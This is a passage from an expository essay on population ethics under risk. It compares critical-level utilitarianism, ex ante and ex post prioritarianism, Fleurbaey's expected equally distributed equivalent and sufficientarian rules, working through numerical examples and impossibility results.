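| Person 1 | 10 | absent | 10 | absent |
| Person 2 | 12 | absent | 12 | absent |
| Person 3 | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 |

State 2 now has a single person at α and contributes nothing. All the value is in state 1, where the three lives are worth 5 + 7 + 15 = 27. This total is the sum of the two states' original values, 12 and 15, so ranking prospects by it is the same as ranking them by their average value. Doing the same to any other prospect turns a comparison under risk into a comparison of two certain populations. For unequal probabilities, the authors split the states into equally likely pieces, which works whenever the probabilities are rational numbers.

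An egalitarian could object to the judgement about Ann and Bob, because they are equal under the first prospect when both are alive, whereas under the second Bob has 9 and Ann has 1. But the argument's dominance condition never compares living with not living, which is a clear advantage for anyone who shares the view of Bossert and the other two economists about non-existence. *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2016) also extends Harsanyi's theorem to variable populations without assuming expected utility, but according to Gustafsson and colleagues, one of its axioms does involve such a comparison.

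### If no single α is right

There may be no fact about exactly where α lies, and some populations of different sizes may be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as one another. In *What Forms for Incomplete Population Ethics Does Social Expected Multi-Utility Permit?*, Lederman, Tarsney and Spears (2024) examine how this would affect the formula. They suppose that society has a set of value functions and ranks one lottery at least as high as another only when every function in the set agrees.

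They add an axiom called Personal Good for comparing lotteries in which each possible person has the same chance of existing. One lottery is better than another if it gives some people, given that they exist, at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some, and leaves everyone else's prospects unchanged. Together with basic conditions and complete rankings for any fixed population, this axiom gives the formula again, but with a set of critical levels instead of one. In the asteroid case, where acting is better if α is below 15, acting would still be better with a set from 5 to 10, but the two options would be unranked with a set from 10 to 20.

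A second result removes even that much incompleteness. It uses Negative Dominance, the axiom that a lottery cannot be better than another if none of its possible outcomes is at least as good as any of the other's. Suppose the critical levels run from 0 to 10. Lottery P gives an even chance of three people at 5, 6 and 6, or just the first person at 5. Lottery Q is certain to produce two people at 5, the first person and one of the other two, who are equally likely to be chosen. Each of those two has a one-in-two chance of living under both lotteries, at 6 under P and at 5 under Q, so P is better according to Personal Good. But neither of P's outcomes is comparable with two people at 5, because at α = 0 the group of three is better than the pair and the single person is worse, and at α = 10 both rankings reverse. P is therefore not better according to Negative Dominance. Both axioms can hold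 only if there is a single critical level.

P is worth 11 − 2α and Q is worth 10 − 2α, so P is ahead by 1 at every critical level in the set, even though the levels disagree about each pair of outcomes. This explains why P is better, although Lederman and colleagues argue that such a ranking is hard to explain without Negative Dominance. Someone who believes in a range of critical levels can therefore reasonably give up Negative Dominance. The adding and averaging would remain, and only the single α would go. Lederman and colleagues also mention more radical options, such as rejecting Personal Good or denying that we can learn anything about rankings of outcomes from rankings of lotteries.

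### Neutrality towards risk in population size

The formula's neutrality towards risk in population size is hardest to accept when extinction is possible. If all future people would live at the same level as everyone who has lived so far, the formula ranks the certainty of 100 billion more people equal to an even chance of 200 billion more or none. Many people would think the gamble far worse, because it carries a one-in-two chance of human extinction. With extinction in mind, Bommier and Zuber had explored a principle that instead implies a preference for catastrophe avoidance. Spears and Zuber themselves list the formula's neutrality among its possible drawbacks.

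They reply that the axiom is weak because so many rival principles satisfy it. These include average and total utilitarianism, with or without a critical level, maximin, which depends only on how well off the worst-off person is, and the economist Marc Fleurbaey's egalitarian criterion. The main exceptions are "variable value" principles, under which extra lives count for less as the population grows, and these already violate existence independence.

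This reply is weaker than the length of the list suggests. When everyone has the same utility, average utilitarianism and maximin are indifferent to population size, so they must also be indifferent to risk in it. Their agreement is therefore little evidence about whether someone who does value additional lives should accept risk in their number.

One can be averse to this risk and still use most of the theory. The exponential ϕ allows this and keeps existence independence, even for people who are certain to exist but face risk. But it conflicts with ex ante Pareto, as the example of ten people with an even chance of 0 or 4 showed. The other option is to let critical levels rise with population size. If the level is 0 for the first ten billion people and 10 after that, ten billion lives at 20 are worth 200 (in billions), while an even chance of five or fifteen billion such lives is worth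 only 175. This option satisfies ex ante Pareto for complete prospects but violates existence independence.

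## Whether to judge people's prospects or the results

A curved g conflicts with ex ante Pareto just as a curved ϕ does. Suppose the same people live whatever happens, and each has an even chance of a life at 0 or a life at 100, so each person's expected utility is 50. If g is the square root, the five-step rule scores the gamble at ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5 per person, while a certain life at 45 scores √45, or about 6.71. The critical level drops out because the population is the same. The rule therefore ranks a certain 45 for everyone above the gamble, although the gamble gives everyone higher expected utility. An ex ante version of the rule, which applies g to each person's expected utility, ranks the gamble higher, by 7.07 to 6.71.

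Inequality plays no part in this result, because everyone fares the same whichever way the gamble goes, and the ranking would be the same for a single person. The curvature of g is meant to give priority to the worse off, but it also makes the rule count risk against a prospect, which Spears and Zuber describe as adding risk aversion over lifetime utility.

With a linear g and the Bernoulli hypothesis, the two approaches give the same ranking, because the order of adding and averaging does not matter. Without the Bernoulli hypothesis, expected lifetime utility no longer measures what a prospect is worth to someone. If people ranked prospects by the expected square root of their well-being, they would all choose the certain 45, and the rule with the square-root g would also rank it first.

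The agreement also requires everyone to use the same probabilities. Suppose Ann is 90% sure of one state and Bob is 90% sure of the other, and each bets on the state they expect. The winner gains 4 and the loser loses 5. Each expects to gain 3.1, but the total falls by 1 in both states. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*, explain that ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible when probabilities are given but not when people form their own. Bossert's work with Blackorby and Donaldson covers only the case where probabilities are given.

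### What the impossibility result supports

In the 2003 paper, Blackorby and colleagues consider dropping the Bernoulli hypothesis from their argument for utilitarianism and assuming only that people satisfy standard expected-utility theory. They find that no social ranking can then meet the paper's other conditions. Two of those conditions together make the ranking of prospects depend only on ex ante utilities, in the same way whatever people's attitudes to risk.

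The same ex ante utilities can require different social rankings, depending on how people rank prospects. Suppose two prospects give two people ex ante utilities of (9, 1) and (4, 4). If both people satisfy the Bernoulli hypothesis, the earlier proof applies and society must compare totals, so the first prospect is better by 10 to 8. Now suppose instead that both rank prospects by the expected square root of lifetime utility. An ex ante utility of 9 still means that the prospect is as good for the person as a lifetime utility of 9 for certain. But the proof now applies to the square roots, so society must compare 3 + 1 with 2 + 2, and the prospects tie.

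Blackorby and colleagues regard this result, together with their theorem for the Bernoulli case, as "a strong argument in favour of utilitarianism". The strength of this argument depends on whether one rule for ranking ex ante utilities should serve every possible set of attitudes to risk. The contradiction does not arise if we consider only the attitudes people actually have. Blackorby and colleagues acknowledge that society could then rank prospects by a sum of transformed ex ante utilities, but they prefer the more demanding framework. Someone who thinks that attitudes to risk are relevant in their own right has little reason to accept that framework.

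Blackorby and colleagues also concede that ex post welfarism, which ranks prospects using the well-being people actually end up with, may be easier to defend than ex ante welfarism. Their example is a rule that gives more weight to people who rank lower within each state. With two people, the better off gets a weight of ¼ and the worse off ¾. If one person will have 10 and the other 0, and a coin decides which, each state is worth 2.5. A certain 5 for both is worth 5. Each person expects 5 either way, so the rule violates ex ante Pareto. They say that social rationality here "trumps individual rationality".

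### Diamond's coin toss

The economist Peter Diamond objected to social expected utility in 1967. Suppose that one of two people can have a life at 10 and the other will have a life at 0. We could give the better life to the first person outright or toss a coin. The two possible results are equally good by anonymity, so their average is no better than either one. Social expected utility therefore ranks the toss no higher than choosing the first person outright, although many people would think the toss fairer.

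Diamond and the economist Amartya Sen suggested dropping social expected utility for this reason. The ex ante rule with a square-root g drops it and ranks the toss above the gift, by 4.5 to 3.2. But suppose the first person wins the toss. An evaluator who looks only at what can still happen faces the original choice again, and a second toss again ranks above the gift. To stop tossing, the evaluator has to consider the chance that the second person had. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism*, point out that Diamond's approach and several related ones depend in this way on states that never occurred.

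Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, answers Diamond by counting the fairness of the procedure as part of the social state. Losing a fair coin toss and never having had a chance are then different outcomes, so social expected utility can rank them differently. For a welfarist like Bossert, though, this helps only if the difference affects someone's lifetime utility.

The ex ante rule has another problem when it is applied to people who may never exist. Suppose a couple will have one child with a utility of 12, and α is 5. If it is certain which child they will have, that child adds √12 − √5, about 1.23. If a coin toss decides between two possible children, we can assign α to the child who doesn't exist, so that each has an expected utility of 8.5. Together they add 2(√8.5 − √5), about 1.36. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss higher, even though exactly one child exists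 in every state, with a utility of 12. If non-existence has no value for anyone, as Bossert and the other two economists hold, the child who never exists has lost nothing, and it is hard to see whom the toss treats fairly.

### Fleurbaey's alternative

Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes a class of criteria under the name "expected equally distributed equivalent". For each state, one finds the utility level that would be exactly as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. With a square-root g, two people at 9 and 1 have an average root of 2, so their equivalent is 4. The value of a prospect is the average of these equivalents:

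Σₛ pₛ g⁻¹[(1/nₛ) Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ)],

where nₛ is the number of people in state s. This is the version of the criterion that Spears and Zuber use.

When everyone shares the same fate, there is no inequality for g to act on. The even chance of 0 or 100 for all is therefore worth 50 and beats a certain 45, in line with each person's expected value. In Diamond's case, the criterion values the toss and the gift equally at 2.5, as an ex post criterion would, because both leave one person at 10 and the other at 0. In an earlier draft, *Assessing risky social decisions*, Fleurbaey (2006) defends the ex post approach against Diamond and considers how it might allow for ex ante fairness.

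Spears and Zuber use an example with two possible people to show the contrast with the additive rule. In the first prospect, both exist at 1 or neither does, with equal probability. In the second, exactly one of them exists at 1 in each state. The additive rule is indifferent for any α, since the expected number of lives is one in both prospects. Fleurbaey's formula is undefined for a state with nobody in it, so we have to supply a value. If an empty world is worth 0, the first prospect scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 and the second scores 1. They tie only if an empty world is worth 1. Spears and Zuber find the preference for the second prospect striking because nobody who exists is worse off than anyone else.

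In practice the world is never empty, because some people have already lived, but including them doesn't settle the matter. If one past person lived at 1, the two options tie. If that person lived at 4, the option where both or neither exist scores higher, 2.89 to 2.25. If that person lived at 0, the option where exactly one exists scores higher, 0.25 to 0.22. The choice therefore depends on how well someone lived long ago, which existence independence forbids.

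In another of their cases, the criterion favours giving a chance of existence to the person who would have the worse life. One possible person would live at 2 and two others at 1. There are four equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Fleurbaey's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | one at 2 | one at 2, one at 1 | nobody | one at 1 | 1.11 |
| Second option | one at 2 | one at 1 | one at 1 | one at 1 | 1.25 |

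The second option takes a ¼ chance of existing from the person who would live at 2 and gives it to one who would live at 1. The additive rule ranks the first option higher, by ¼[g(2) − g(1)]. If an empty world is assigned 0 and g is the square root, Fleurbaey's criterion ranks the second higher. Spears and Zuber call this levelling down to avoid inequality, since people at 2 and 1 live together in state 2 of the first option.

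But inequality explains very little of this result. With a linear g, which ignores inequality, the second option still scores higher, 1.25 to 1.125. Most of the difference comes from the empty state and from the use of averages, which ignore the number of people. A defender of the criterion could multiply each state's equivalent by its population, as in the total version that Spears and Zuber mention. That version ranks the options equally in the case of two possible people and ranks the first option higher in the table.

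Even so, concern for inequality can lead the total version to level down. Suppose there are two equally likely states. One person is certain to live at 100, and another exists only in state 1, at 1. We can add either a person at 2 in state 2 or a person at 1 in state 1. The first choice scores about 63 on the total version and the second 74, because the second confines the inequality to one state. With a linear g, adding the person at 2 would score higher. Spears and Zuber's objection therefore still applies after the repair, although their example doesn't show it clearly.

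Asheim and Zuber instead treat a person's possible lives in different states as if they belonged to different people, and line up all the possible lives from worst to best. Each life takes up a length of the line equal to its probability, and gets less weight the further along the line it falls. Its contribution is that weight multiplied by g(u) − g(α). Two possible lives at the same level, each with a one-in-two chance, therefore count the same as one certain life at that level. Unlike Fleurbaey's criterion, this ranking doesn't depend on which people fare badly together. But it lets a possible catastrophe affect how much inequality is acceptable in other states, which Asheim and Zuber defend by arguing that the catastrophe's victims have the more urgent claim. This is the same dependence on unrealized states that causes trouble for Diamond's approach.

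### Priority and sufficiency for a fixed population

In a 2025 paper, Adler and colleagues give the ex post rule with a curved g its own axioms, for a fixed population of at least three people. Under the central axiom, prospect independence of the unconcerned, the ranking of two options must not depend on the utilities of people whose utility in each state is the same under both options.

Unlike the independence axiom that Spears and Zuber use, this one also covers unaffected people whose utilities are uncertain. Adler and colleagues point out that these people often include the dead, since we may not know how well someone like Cleopatra lived.

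The stronger axiom rules out the exponential ϕ, which passed the earlier test. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and one person can receive 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, or the reverse. Someone who is unaffected by the choice has 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. The first option leads to totals of 20 and 0, worth 0.43 on average, and the second to totals of 10 and 10, worth 0.63. If the unaffected person has 0 and then 10 instead, the ranking reverses. Only a linear ϕ avoids every such reversal. Adler and colleagues prove that the axiom, together with social expected utility, anonymity, continuity and strong Pareto for riskless prospects, leads to the rule

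Σₛ pₛ Σᵢ g(uᵢₛ).

If we also require that, when there is no risk, a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement as long as it does not reverse their positions, g must be strictly concave and the result is ex post prioritarianism. Anonymity then follows from the other axioms.

The paper also covers sufficientarianism, the view that what matters most is that everyone has enough. A threshold θ, which the authors compare to a poverty line, marks what counts as enough. Their ex post version first adds up the transformed shortfalls below θ in each state and averages these totals over states. How far people are above θ counts only if two prospects tie on this measure. People below the threshold therefore have absolute priority, and no gain above θ can make up for a larger expected shortfall.

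Absolute priority conflicts with social expected utility if we also accept strong Pareto for riskless prospects. Suppose one person is at some level just below θ and everyone else is at θ + 1. Moving the others to θ + 2 is an improvement, so it must raise social value. But raising the first person slightly must count for more than any such improvement. Each level below θ would therefore need its own separate range of social values. Every range contains a fraction, so each level would need a different fraction. But there are more levels than fractions, so no numerical scale can represent the ranking.

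Adler and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to require social expected utility only among prospects in which nobody is ever above θ, and separately among those in which nobody is ever below it. The second is to ignore gains above θ, which restores social expected utility and continuity but gives up part of strong Pareto. Suppose θ is 10 and everyone has 5 in one state and 30 in the other. Raising the 30 to 35 is an improvement under the first approach but makes no difference under the second.

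Both approaches violate ex ante Pareto even when everyone faces the same risk. With θ at 10, they rank a certain 10 for everyone above a 99% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 9, and would do so even if the chance of 9 were one in a million. Adler and colleagues see attention to unlikely shortfalls as a distinctive feature of the approach, but it seems a serious drawback in practice. Almost every real policy carries some risk that someone will fall below the threshold, and exact ties are rare, so lives above the threshold would hardly ever affect a choice.

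The threshold θ determines whether a person has enough, while the critical level α determines whether adding a person improves the outcome. If θ is 10 and α is 2, someone added at level 5 does not have enough, yet critical-level utilitarianism counts the addition as an improvement. The 2025 paper needs no α because its population is fixed, and it leaves varying populations to future work. Assigning α to absent people, as the 2003 paper does, would extend the 2025 paper's prioritarian result to varying populations and yield the five-step rule again, now with a concave g.

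### Three conditions that cannot all hold

Ex post prioritarianism also violates ex ante Pareto under equal risk, as the gamble between 0 and 100 showed. Adler and colleagues prove that anyone who accepts both their independence axiom and a preference for equality within each state must violate it. With two equally likely states, Ann and Bob can both have 2 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, or both can have 1 for certain. They face the same risk and each expects 1 either way, so Pareto under equal risk makes these options equally good. But 1 each is better than giving Ann 2 in state 1 and Bob 2 in state 2, with 0 otherwise, because the totals are the same and the results are more equal. An equal chance of both having 2 or both having 0 is therefore better than one having 2 and the other 0 in each state.

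Ann's prospect is the same in both, so independence lets us change it to 0 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Ann and Bob now have opposite fates if Bob gets 2 in state 1, and a shared fate if he gets 2 in state 2. The ranking of Bob's two prospects must stay the same, so opposite fates are now better. This contradicts the same argument with the states reversed.

Utilitarianism lacks a preference for equality, ex post prioritarianism violates Pareto under equal risk, and Fleurbaey's criterion violates independence. In *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013), Fleurbaey and Zuber look for members of Fleurbaey's class that at least ignore the utilities of the dead. They find only utilitarianism and a special multiplicative form, which requires limits on the range of individual utilities.

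Adler and colleagues add that Fleurbaey's criterion respects people's prospects less fully than it seems to. If Bob's 2 moves from one equally likely state to the other, nobody's prospects change. The ex post prioritarian rule is indifferent to the move, but Fleurbaey's criterion is not. A defender can reply that the move creates inequality in both states, which the criterion is meant to detect.

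### What to settle before choosing

An evaluator should first decide what the utility numbers measure. If they already reflect people's attitudes to risk, a concave g adds caution that needs its own defence. If they measure only how well lives go, the evaluator also needs to know how people would weigh a chance of a bad life against a chance of a good one. Everyone must also agree on the probabilities, because otherwise even the untransformed rule can conflict with what everyone expects.

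Three choices then separate the rules. The table uses a square-root g except in the last row.

| | Everyone at 0 or 100, or 45 for sure? | Toss a coin for the life at 10, or give it outright? | Ann and Bob: shared or opposite fates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante prioritarian | Gamble | Toss | Tie |
| Ex post prioritarian | 45 for sure | Tie | Tie |
| Fleurbaey | Gamble | Tie | Shared |
| Utilitarian | Gamble | Tie | Tie |

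No row fits someone who wants the gamble, the toss and shared fates. That person has to decide which of the three judgements to give up, and should decide before seeing which policy each rule favours. If the policy also affects who will exist, they must also choose α and check that the chosen rule's answer doesn't depend on how well the dead lived.
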